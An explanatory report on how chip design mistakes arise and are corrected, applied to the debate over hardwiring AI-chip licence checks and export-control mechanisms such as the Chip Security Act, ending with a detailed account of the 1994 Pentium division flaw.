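# Silicon errata and the cost of design mistakes that cannot be corrected after manufacture

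## How chip design mistakes arise and how they are corrected

A computer chip is a piece of silicon printed with a pattern of transistors and wires. A large AI chip has about 80 billion transistors, and nobody can change the pattern after the factory prints it. Engineers make mistakes in these patterns, and almost every complex chip goes on sale with some mistakes still in it. An erratum (plural errata) is a mistake that the manufacturer has published. The processor maker AMD (2023) defines it as a deviation from the product's specification. Most errata cause problems for very few customers.

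Design mistakes matter more if the chip has to enforce a rule. Some researchers want to regulate AI partly through governance mechanisms, which are chip features that limit, measure or report the chip's use for a regulator or the parties to an agreement. The usual example is a licence check, which stops an AI chip from computing unless its owner holds current permission. The check could be in firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, which the manufacturer can usually replace after sale. It could also be hardwired, meaning fixed at manufacture in the circuit or in read-only memory, where no later update can change it. Hardwiring stops the owner from rewriting the rule, but it also stops the manufacturer from fixing mistakes in it.

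### From specification to tape-out

A chip starts as a specification, a document setting out what the circuit has to do. Specifications are often incomplete or wrong, and they change during the work. Foster, who reported a 2022 survey of chip projects for the design-software company Siemens, called this a common complaint among verification engineers, although errors in the design itself caused more of the functional flaws. At this stage, a mistake can be corrected by editing the document. If it is left in, it becomes hard to detect, because a circuit that correctly implements a bad specification has no erratum in AMD's sense. For example, if the drafters of a licence rule forget the case where a new licence arrives before the old one has expired, no later comparison of the chip with its specification will reveal the omission.

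Engineers then write the circuit as code at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the values the circuit stores and how it computes the next ones at each tick of the clock. According to *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), a study of security bugs in hardware, a single module averages several hundred lines of code and a whole chip can easily approach 100,000. The mistakes are mundane, such as a wrong constant, a reversed condition or a missing case. *Automating Postsilicon Debugging and Repair* (Chang, Markov and Bertacco, 2008) breaks down the errors from seven student processor projects. A signal taken from the wrong source accounted for 30 percent, a missing component for about 15 percent and a missing inversion (a 1 that should have been a 0, or the reverse) for 10 percent. Complex or conceptual errors made up less than 8 percent.

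Student work from the 1990s is weak evidence about industry, but professional designers make the same kinds of mistakes. AMD sold its EPYC 7002 server processors with an error-reporting register whose control bits are inverted, so a 0 turns the function on and a 1 turns it off. Intel (2026) reports that memory-protection hardware in its Core Series 3 processors omits a check that a reserved field is zero, though Intel knows of no practical consequence. In a licence check, a single inverted bit or omitted comparison could leave the rule with no effect.

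While the design is still RTL code, engineers can fix a mistake by changing a few lines and running the tests again. Finding the mistake is harder. Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder, in *Patching Processor Design Errors* (2006), put validation and testing at 50 to 70 percent of the effort that goes into new hardware. Most of this work is simulation, in which engineers run the RTL as a program, feed it inputs and compare the outputs with the ones they expect. Simulation is orders of magnitude slower than a finished chip, so it covers only a small part of what the circuit can do. A test can also miss a mistake if it rests on the same misreading of the specification as the code. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a circuit has a stated property for all inputs the proof covers. It can catch some of the mistakes that simulation misses, but only those that violate a property somebody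 thought to state.

Software next turns the RTL into logic gates and then into a layout, the drawing of every transistor and wire. Electrical mistakes enter at this stage. A gate may be too weak to drive its wire, two signals may race each other, or one wire may disturb its neighbour. Some shapes cannot be printed, and design rule checking exists to catch those. According to Ferguson's *6 frequent design rule checking errors every IC designer should know*, rework takes days or weeks if the layout fails this check. If it passes, the finished design goes to the factory, a step engineers call tape-out.

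### Masks, first silicon and respins

The factory makes a mask set, the patterned plates it uses to print the chip's layers. The base layers form the transistors, and the metal layers above connect them. Any later change to the circuit requires new masks, and Siemens notes that these get more expensive with every generation of manufacturing.

The first chips to come back from manufacture, called first silicon, run at full speed, so tests can go much further than simulation did and trigger mistakes more easily. The mistakes are harder to locate, however, because engineers cannot observe most of the signals inside the chip. Chang and colleagues put this phase at 35 percent of the time it takes to complete a chip. The obvious mistakes have been removed before this phase, and those that remain tend to cause failures only for a few particular inputs. To try out a repair, engineers can use a focused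 ion beam to cut or add wires on a single chip, but they cannot create a transistor this way.

Correcting the design itself takes a respin, a further round of masks and manufacture that produces a new stepping, or numbered revision of the chip. The cheaper kind of respin changes only the metal layers and leaves the transistors alone. Designers prepare for it by scattering unconnected gates ("spare cells") across the layout, so that new wiring can add a little logic. If a correction needs larger transistors, or more gates than there are spares nearby, base layers must be remade too. Narayanasamy and colleagues call the respin the most capable and most costly remedy after manufacture, and warn that it can introduce new bugs. Respins are also normal. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first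 version was good enough to go into production.

A respin can correct errata in new chips, but it cannot repair chips already sold. In July 2025, the British computer maker Raspberry Pi announced the A4 stepping of its RP2350 microcontroller, which replaced the original A2, in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. By changing only the metal layers, the company fixed a leaking input circuit and rewrote the boot ROM, the permanent memory holding the first code the chip runs. It left several other errata in place because correcting them would have meant reimplementing the whole design, and relied instead on workarounds, which are changes in software, settings or use that avoid an erratum without changing the circuit. The company stopped making A2 and withdrew unsold stock, but the A2 chips customers already had remained uncorrected. *Intel's $475 million error* describes the same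 problem in 1994, when Intel corrected the Pentium's faulty division circuitry in new chips while the old ones continued to give wrong answers.

### Design mistakes, defects and ageing

Volume production adds a different kind of fault, the manufacturing defect. A speck of dust or a badly printed wire can ruin one chip but not the next. Each defect affects a small fraction of the output, and the factory tests the chips and throws the bad ones away. Ageing, the slow wear of transistors and wires under heat and current, also affects chips individually. In both cases the owner can fix the problem by replacing the chip with another copy.

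A design mistake is present in every chip made from that design. Intel tells system builders to assume that all errata listed for a stepping are present on all devices of that stepping, and a replacement from the same stepping has the same mistake. Adding a second identical circuit inside a chip guards against a defect in the first, but not against an error in the design they share.

A design mistake can look like ageing from outside, as AMD's erratum 1474 does at first. A core in an EPYC 7002 processor hangs about 1,044 days after the last reset because it fails to wake from a deep power-saving state. But a reboot restarts the count, whereas it could not repair a worn-out transistor, and AMD lists the fault against the whole processor revision.

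An erratum entry normally gives the problem, its effect, any workaround and a status. Intel's statuses are "Planned Fix", "Fixed" and "No Fix". "Fixed" includes corrections in firmware or software that leave the circuit unchanged. *RemembERR*, a database of Intel and AMD errata from 2008 to 2022, contains 1,128 distinct ones.

### What can change after sale

| Part of the chip | What the manufacturer or owner can do after sale | Limit |
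|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Install a new version signed by the manufacturer | Somebody has to install it |
| Loadable microcode | Replace the internal steps that carry out an instruction | Works only for functions that microcode controls |
| Settings | Switch a feature off or adjust its timing | Works only where designers provided the switch |
| Fuses | Set a bit permanently | Nobody can set it back |
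| Logic gates and mask ROM | Nothing | Correction needs a new chip |

Modern processors translate some instructions into sequences of simpler internal operations, called microcode, and the manufacturer can distribute new sequences in an update. This works well for a fault in one instruction but less well for a fault that depends on a rare coincidence of events, because the chip may then run the slower, corrected sequence every time to avoid one bad case in millions. Changing a setting is even less precise. Narayanasamy and colleagues cite a Pentium 4 error that start-up software avoids by switching off cache prefetching, which fetches data early to save time. Both methods work around the error but leave it in the silicon.

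Mask ROM holds data or code, but like logic gates, it cannot be changed after manufacture because its contents are part of the pattern printed on the chip. Raspberry Pi could change its boot ROM only by changing the chip's wiring.

Designers can make some mistakes correctable after manufacture if they plan ahead. *Theoretical Patchability Quantification for IP-Level Hardware Patching Designs* (2023) describes replacing chosen internal wires with switches, so that patching hardware can later override their signals. Narayanasamy and colleagues proposed a programmable unit that detects the conditions of a known error and starts a recovery. From published errata, they estimated that the unit and its recovery methods could handle 69 percent of errors in the Pentium 4 and 78 percent of those in AMD's 64-bit processors without loss of function. Both schemes require engineers to choose before tape-out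 which signals they may later need to access. Patching also poses a risk in a governance mechanism, because whoever controls the patching unit could use it to disable the rule that the mechanism enforces.

### The same licence check in firmware and in gates

James Petrie has published designs for both. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, put the check in firmware. A regulator signs a small file, the licence, which contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, the firmware makes four tests:

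- the identity in the licence matches the chip;
- the licence number is larger than the largest one already used;
- the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance);
- the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

If all four succeed, the firmware records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip compute while the meter runs down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it has a new licence.

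Now suppose the programmer writes "at least as large as" in the second test, where the design calls for "larger than". The chip will keep accepting its last licence indefinitely. The manufacturer corrects one line and issues new firmware. Owners install it and advance a ratchet, a one-way record of the oldest version the chip may run, so that nobody can reload the faulty one. The correction takes little engineering work. Getting the update onto the chips may be harder, because an owner with unlimited free use has little reason to install it and no longer needs the regulator's next licence. Firmware also still depends on hardwired logic, because something the firmware cannot change has to check that it is genuine. Designers often put the first step of that check in boot ROM. Three of the errata that Raspberry Pi corrected in its A4 stepping were security flaws in boot ROM.

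Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the licence check into logic gates. The design uses security blocks, small circuits that each stop part of the chip from working without a valid licence. A block generates a random 128-bit number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature with a public key stored in mask ROM, then raises its allowance of operations. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the logic the block controls halts.

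The random number prevents reuse of old licences, as the licence number did in firmware, because an old licence does not match a new number. The equivalent mistake would be RTL that keeps the old number after the block has accepted a licence. The owner could then submit the same licence repeatedly while the chip stays powered. The fault is in the hardware, so there is no code to replace. It affects every block of that design on every chip of that stepping, and a respin helps only the chips not yet made. For existing chips, the choice is to tolerate the fault or replace the hardware.

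In October 2025, AMD disclosed that two forms of the random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return zero too often to be random, while reporting success. It advised programmers to use a third, unaffected form in the meantime and issued corrections through microcode and firmware. A security block with the same fault would keep issuing zero as its challenge, so one saved licence would work each time. If the block were made only of gates, the fault could not be corrected as AMD's was, because the block would have no microcode to update.

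### Failing open and failing locked

In all these licence examples the mechanism fails open, meaning that the mistake lets through use that the mechanism should have stopped. Intel's Xeon 6900E+ server processors contain a real fault of this type, though in a feature unrelated to governance. The feature limits how much memory traffic a program can generate. Intel (2026) reports that the hardware cannot guarantee the limit at the strictest setting. Intel has identified no workaround and plans no fix.

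A mechanism fails locked when a mistake stops use that it should have allowed. AMD's 1,044-day hang is comparable, because the core stops even though the customer has done nothing wrong. AMD plans no fix there either, but the owner can reboot in time or disable the power-saving state. In a hardwired licence check, a single wrong bit in the stored public key would make every genuine licence look forged. Engineers would notice that on the first day with first silicon, if simulation had not already shown it, and fixing it would require a respin. A meter one bit too narrow is more dangerous, because it might overflow only on an unusually large licence and so go unnoticed until after sale. Even then, the regulator could work around the fault without changing the chip by issuing smaller licences.

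Workarounds like these depend on someone wanting the chip to behave as specified. If a chip meant to enforce a rule blocks permitted use by mistake, its owner will report the fault and apply any available fix. But if it allows forbidden use, the owner may keep quiet. If the manufacturer then publishes the erratum as usual, every other owner learns how to get past the rule.

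## Should a governance rule be fixed in silicon? The competing positions

The US Congress may soon require governance mechanisms on exported AI chips, but it has so far left open whether they should be hardwired. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a way to detect whether an advanced AI chip sold abroad has ended up in a country such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. Its supporters then chose to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would include it along with two other bills on chip exports.

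Negotiations ran through November. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and that the full defence bill could appear that week. Both houses must still pass it and the president must sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent. Caution is reasonable because an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate as an amendment to the 2025 defence bill, but by December 2025 Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported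 that negotiators would leave it out.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act is about location, not licences, and its wording is loose. The version that the committee passed in March defines a chip security mechanism as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or else a physical one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that inspections are only one option among about four and that the Commerce Department may choose whichever it likes. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the options:

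- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer said the chips would be;
- periodic certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips and can account for them;
- "ping-based" location checks, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

In a ping, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A mistake in the code that answers the ping would be in firmware, so the manufacturer could correct it after sale.

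The timetable also makes a requirement for new circuits unlikely. The March text gives the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement, and limits it to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. New chips take years to design, so a mechanism that needed new gates would be unlikely to qualify. An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga drafted for the House defence bill in June (Huizenga, 2026) would move even more slowly, beginning with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for industry to adopt them.

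The Act would not require an off-switch either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. So even if the Act becomes law as drafted, an American chip company could comply without hardwiring anything. People who argue for hardwiring want more than the Act offers. They want a chip that stops working unless it has permission, even when its owner is a well-funded group that has the chip in a laboratory.

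### For hardwiring: thousands of security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check from firmware into logic gates to address a weakness in the 2024 firmware version. The firmware check relies on a single piece of security hardware already on the chip. An attacker who defeats it, for instance by disturbing its power supply as it compares a signature, can use the whole chip without a licence. Petrie wants to place thousands of independent checks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

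Each of these security blocks controls a small but essential function of the chip. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that routes data packets left or right according to the first bit of the address. If the block disables that function, packets go to the wrong place and the computation produces wrong results.

When the chip powers on, every block's usage allowance is zero. Other circuitry on the chip collects the blocks' random numbers, and the owner sends them to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for each number with a private key that it keeps off the chip. Since the allowance runs down with use, the authoriser can turn a chip off by declining to renew its licences. A thief could block a direct "off" command by keeping a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

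An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block repeated its random number. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches one from any earlier licence at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming a thousand blocks in each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years. Those assumptions give 3.65 trillion licences, but Petrie's figure is 36 trillion, an error that does no harm here but might in RTL. The true chance is about a tenth of Petrie's estimate.

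With public-key cryptography, the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie considered storing the public key in antifuses, which are bits that can be set permanently after manufacture, but preferred mask ROM because it leaves less opportunity for anyone to install the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. The drawback is that nobody can install a different key later.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. Petrie assumes they would take up the same share of the chip's area. The added silicon would cost little, but the blocks could make the layout harder to complete, since wires and timing have to fit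 around them.

The redundancy protects against attacks that have to be repeated at each block. If an attacker has to cut and rejoin wires with a focused ion beam, ten thousand blocks mean thousands of delicate edits per chip. Redundancy does not help against a design mistake that all the blocks share. If an owner learns of a mistake that makes the blocks fail open, they can use it against all ten thousand at once, and on every other chip with the same design, without a laboratory. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and exploiting a shared mistake is the cheapest way to reach that scale.

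Petrie recognises part of this problem and suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that no single vulnerability unlocks the whole chip. One kind would replace the random number with a counter, because random number generators are hard to verify. It would record each licence by setting an antifuse, and 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. A second would use symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same secret key, because a quantum computer might one day break public-key cryptography. Another would use no cryptography. The factory would give each block 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence would have to include 50 of them, which the block would select. After about a hundred licences, an eavesdropper might have seen half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations at one guess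 a second would take about a year.

Designs this different are unlikely to share a mistake in their cryptography, but they could share a misreading of the specification or a faulty allowance counter that one engineer copied into all of them. The protection they offer depends on how independent their mistakes are. Petrie's cheaper suggestion, making several physical layouts from the same RTL, would guard against mistakes in the layout but not in the RTL itself.

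Variety also creates a risk for legitimate users. Each kind of block controls something the chip needs, so a mistake that locks any one kind stops the chip. Petrie acknowledges that "flaws in security blocks could block legitimate chip usage", and replies that engineers can reduce this risk with the methods they already use for the many other ready-made circuit blocks in a chip. The reply is somewhat persuasive for mistakes that lock the chip, since early testing will probably expose them. But those methods have left errata in almost every complex chip on the market, and manufacturers tolerate the errata largely because they can find workarounds. The methods are even less effective against a block that accepts something it should refuse, since a tester has to think of the forbidden input before trying it.

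The chip could also be wrong even if every block is correct. Petrie lists an attack in which the owner rewrites a program to use only paths through the chip that no block controls. The proposed defence is to audit the finished layout and confirm that several blocks guard every path. If the audit misses an unguarded path, the mistake lies outside the blocks, and careful block design would not have prevented it.

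### Against: Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association

Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, rejected the whole idea in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia argues that good security comes from layers of safeguards, so that no single weakness can bring down a system. To show what happens otherwise, it cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. Nvidia would accept optional software that the customer controls, with monitoring, bug reports and "timely patching".

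There are two separate objections here. The first is that an off-switch is a flaw even if it works perfectly, because it gives an outsider power over the owner's machine. This objection would apply to any governance mechanism, including a licence check in firmware. The second is that a mistake in a hardwired switch would be permanent. This objection is specific to hardwiring and is correct as far as it goes, and Nvidia's own example of good practice supports it. The company praises how quickly the industry dealt with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor weaknesses that became public in 2018. Manufacturers could respond quickly to these hardware weaknesses because software and microcode updates could block much of the danger in chips already sold.

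Nvidia wrote its criticism before Petrie published the security-block design, and some of it does not apply to that design. Nvidia objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but owners of Petrie's chip would know about the licences because they would have to request them. Its complaint about single points of failure does not apply to the ten thousand blocks either, but it does apply to the authoriser's private key. Petrie grants that a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, and that chips would stop working permanently if somebody destroyed every copy of it. The proposed remedies are keeping backups in several places, storing the key securely, requiring several parties to act together to use it, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These make theft less likely and limit the damage, but the authoriser still could not cancel a stolen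 key, because the public half is in the ROM of every chip in the batch.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act on different grounds in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives seem to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that they had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

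That is one man's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's conduct since then makes it easier to believe. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced that neocloud providers (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the tool to senators as a means of detecting and preventing smuggling, but his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". After this, it would be hard to argue that tracking in software is infeasible. Huang's statement offers no evidence, however, on whether it is reliable against an owner who wants to defeat it.

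The trade body's doubts and Foster's reply have little bearing on hardwiring, because both concern location tracking, which firmware could handle. If "untested" is a fair objection to tracking, it is a much stronger objection to security blocks, which Petrie presents as a design without reporting any chip that contains them.

The companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. At the 3 December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million on lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill. On the other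 side, a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology came out in favour of the Act in June, according to Perlo (2026) in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A tracking requirement could bring them customers.

These interests are a reason to discount each company's claims about feasibility, which outsiders can do little to check. But they don't affect whether a mistake in a gate is permanent, so a manufacturer that would lose sales from a kill switch can still be right that it could not repair one.

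### For rules that authorised parties can correct

A third position is to enforce the rule with dedicated hardware but let a defined group of people change it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor sits inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors how the chip is used. Its design is open for anyone to inspect, and it runs software, so its rules can change after sale. Petrie has also published versions of the licence in firmware and in gates, and apparently considers all three designs worth developing, for different dates and different opponents.

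One reason to want updates is that policy changes faster than hardware. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Washington still allows the older H200 into China case by case. Petrie's own calculations assume that a chip needs licences for five years, and its designers will have finished well before the first of those years. A circuit that contained the export rules of its design date would enforce outdated rules for much of its life.

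This counts against some hardwired rules and not others. Petrie's blocks check that a licence is genuine but contain no export policy. The authoriser decides each day who gets a licence, so a change in the law needs no change in the circuit. Rules that the chip has to apply itself are more difficult. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp, the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim and others, considers one called a "fixed set", which restricts a chip to fast communication with a particular group of other chips so that buyers cannot combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Somebody has to choose the size of the group. If that number is built into the gates and turns out to be too high, or if developers learn to train dangerous systems on smaller clusters, the rule is out of date even though the circuit works as specified.

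Petrie mentions more ambitious rules as future work, such as licences that allow only specified models to run. A circuit that enforced this would have to recognise a model from the data passing through it, which is much harder than checking a signature. The circuit would be larger, with more room for mistakes, and its specification would probably need revision as models changed. The case for keeping a rule somewhere it can be edited is therefore stronger when the rule is more complex.

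Another reason is that mistakes can be repaired. If the guarantee processor wrongly accepts an expired permission, its maintainers can issue new software. They can do the same if mathematicians weaken the signature scheme or a thief obtains a signing key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from the security features that commercial chips already have, including checks that firmware is genuine and protection against reloading an old version. Aarne and colleagues think these features would need hardening before anyone relied on them against a capable adversary, but the features already offer a way to repair a governance mechanism after sale.

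If an update can repair the rule, an update can also remove it. Anyone who controls the signing keys can send one message that frees every chip that accepts it from the rule, or locks them all. A hardwired mechanism avoids this risk because it accepts no updates. The usual safeguard is to require several signatures. Suppose five governments each hold a key and any three can approve an update. A thief then needs three keys, and the system still works if two are lost. Requiring all five signatures makes abuse harder, but then one lost key or one government's refusal blocks every repair.

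Under an agreement between rivals, a country might refuse to approve a correction. If a mistake lets one country's chips exceed an agreed limit, and the correction needs that country's signature, it can delay by asking for further tests. It may also have sincere doubts about what else the update contains. Owners must then install the update. The authoriser can press them by refusing new licences to chips with old firmware, but this has no effect on a chip that already runs without a licence.

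Even a fully updatable system needs a fixed check that updates are genuine, because otherwise a single forged update could give an attacker permanent control. So the proposals differ mainly in how much they make impossible to correct.

| Mechanism | Fixed at manufacture | Changeable after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking software such as Fleet Intelligence | Nothing specific to the rule | The whole tracking program |
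| Licence check in firmware | The first check that firmware is genuine | The licence logic and the regulator's public key |
| Guarantee processor | The check on updates, and the enclosure | The rules it applies |
| Security blocks | The licence logic, the cryptography and the public key | Who gets a licence, and for how much use |

Attackers can rewrite less with each step down the table, except that the guarantee processor gives up some of that advantage by design. The top row requires the least to be right at tape-out, and the bottom row requires the most.

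### The questions on which the positions part

Some of this disagreement is about trust. People who fear a stolen or misused update key more than a design mistake will lean towards gates, and no survey of chip projects will tell them how far to trust five governments with five keys. The rest depends on matters of fact, for which the chip industry has decades of evidence:

- **How often are chip designs wrong?** Petrie's reply about flawed blocks assumes that ordinary engineering methods are good enough. Published errata and the record of failed first silicon show what those methods achieve. The mistakes that matter here are the ones that survive until after sale, and especially those that have no workaround.
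- **Does a small circuit with a mathematical proof escape that rate?** A block of 40,000 transistors is tiny beside a processor, and formal verification works best on small circuits. If a proof can all but rule out mistakes, Nvidia's point about permanence loses most of its weight. But a proof about one block does not show that every data path runs through a block, or that the drafters of the licence rule thought of every case.
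- **How have earlier hardwired security functions fared?** Nvidia points to one notorious failure, and Petrie to the many ordinary circuit blocks that work. Neither is a fair sample. The closest comparisons are boot ROMs and similar circuits that had to resist attackers for years without an update.
- **What does correction cost, and who would pay?** Before sale the cost is a respin and some months of delay. After sale it is replacement of the chips, and here the direction of the failure matters. Owners of locked chips would hand them in gladly. Owners of chips that no longer need a licence would have every reason to keep them, and a regulator would have to find those chips before it could replace any.

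## The Pentium division flaw of 1994

Intel's Pentium processor went on sale in 1993 with a mistake in its division circuit. The mistake was in a lookup table that took up roughly 4,900 transistor sites on a chip of 3.1 million transistors. One of Petrie's security blocks, at 40,000 transistors, would be about eight times as large. Despite its small size, the faulty table got past Intel's tests and into millions of computers, where Intel could not change it. Outsiders have since worked out the fault in unusual detail, including which digit was wrong and how much money the mistake cost.

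### How the Pentium divided

A person doing long division finds one digit of the answer at a time, subtracts that digit times the divisor, multiplies what is left by ten and starts again. Intel's previous processor, the 486, did the same in binary and got one bit of the answer per clock cycle. For the Pentium, Intel chose SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. The Pentium's version works in base 4 ("radix 4"), so each step yields two bits and division takes about half as long.

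Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets the method out in a few lines. Let d be the divisor and p the partial remainder, the part of the dividend still to be divided. Both start out scaled to lie between 1 and 2. At each step the chip chooses a quotient digit q and computes

next p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The answer is the first digit, plus the second divided by 4, plus the third divided by 16, and so on. Each digit is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, instead of the usual 0 to 3. This saves hardware, because doubling a binary number only requires shifting its bits one place, while multiplying by 3 requires an addition. The negative digits also let the chip correct for a digit that is slightly too large, because the next one can subtract the excess.

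That freedom has a limit. If every remaining digit is 2, the largest available, together they are worth 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which comes to 8/3. No sequence of digits can represent more than that, so p must never exceed (8/3)d in size. A digit q keeps the next p within the limit if p is no more than (2/3)d away from q × d, since four times (2/3)d is (8/3)d. Each digit therefore has a range in which the chip may use it:

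| Digit | Permitted range of p |
|---|---|
| 2 | (4/3)d to (8/3)d |
| 1 | (1/3)d to (5/3)d |
| 0 | −(2/3)d to (2/3)d |
| −1 | −(5/3)d to −(1/3)d |
| −2 | −(8/3)d to −(4/3)d |

The ranges overlap, so rough values of p and d are enough to choose a digit. For example, either 1 or 2 works when p is between (4/3)d and (5/3)d. The Pentium rounds p down to a multiple of 1/8 and d down to a multiple of 1/16, then looks up the digit in a table with 128 rows for p and 16 columns for d, or 2,048 cells. A correct division never reaches the cells at the very top and bottom, and Intel filled those with 0. But the unused area at the top began slightly too low, so five cells that the chip could reach held 0 instead of 2.

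Near the top of the table, the ranges don't overlap, so 2 is the only permitted digit. Edelman calls it a popular misconception that SRT division corrects its own mistakes. It can use either digit where two ranges overlap, but after using a digit outside the permitted range, it never gets back to the right answer.

### A division that goes wrong

The best-known division that the flawed Pentium gets wrong is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. Tim Coe, who designed floating-point circuits at Vitesse Semiconductor, predicted the error, then confirmed it on a Pentium in a computer shop. Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* traces the calculation in base 4. In decimal, the partial remainder p starts at about 1.0004 and the divisor d is 1.4999995, so the limit of (8/3)d is just below 4.

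| Step | p | Digit | Next p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 | −1.9985 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 | −1.9942 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 | −1.9766 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 | −1.9065 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 | −1.6259 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 | −0.5036 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 | 3.9857 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 | 3.9427 |
| 9, correct | 3.9427 | 2 | 3.7709 |
| 9, flawed Pentium | 3.9427 | 0 | 15.7709 |

At step 9 the chip should subtract 2d, or about 3, from 3.9427. That leaves 0.9427, and multiplying by 4 gives 3.7709, which is within the limit. The flawed table returns 0, so the chip subtracts nothing and the next p is 15.7709, almost four times the limit.

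The register that holds p has room only for values from −8 to 8, so 15.7709 wraps round to −0.2291, exactly 16 too low. That happens to be a permitted remainder. The chip carries on, divides the wrong remainder correctly and finishes without any sign of trouble. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, gives the two results:

- correct: 1.333820449136241
- flawed Pentium: 1.333739068902038

The correct and incorrect quotients differ from the fifth significant digit on. Multiplying the incorrect one by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the number being divided, and anyone with a spreadsheet could check this. The error is about as large as the flaw can cause. Edelman proved that the flaw cannot affect a division before the ninth step, when the leading digits are already right.

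### Why so few divisions fail

For randomly chosen numbers, about one division in 9 billion fails, though five bad cells out of 2,048 might suggest a failure every few hundred divisions. The rate is so low because of how the chip adds.

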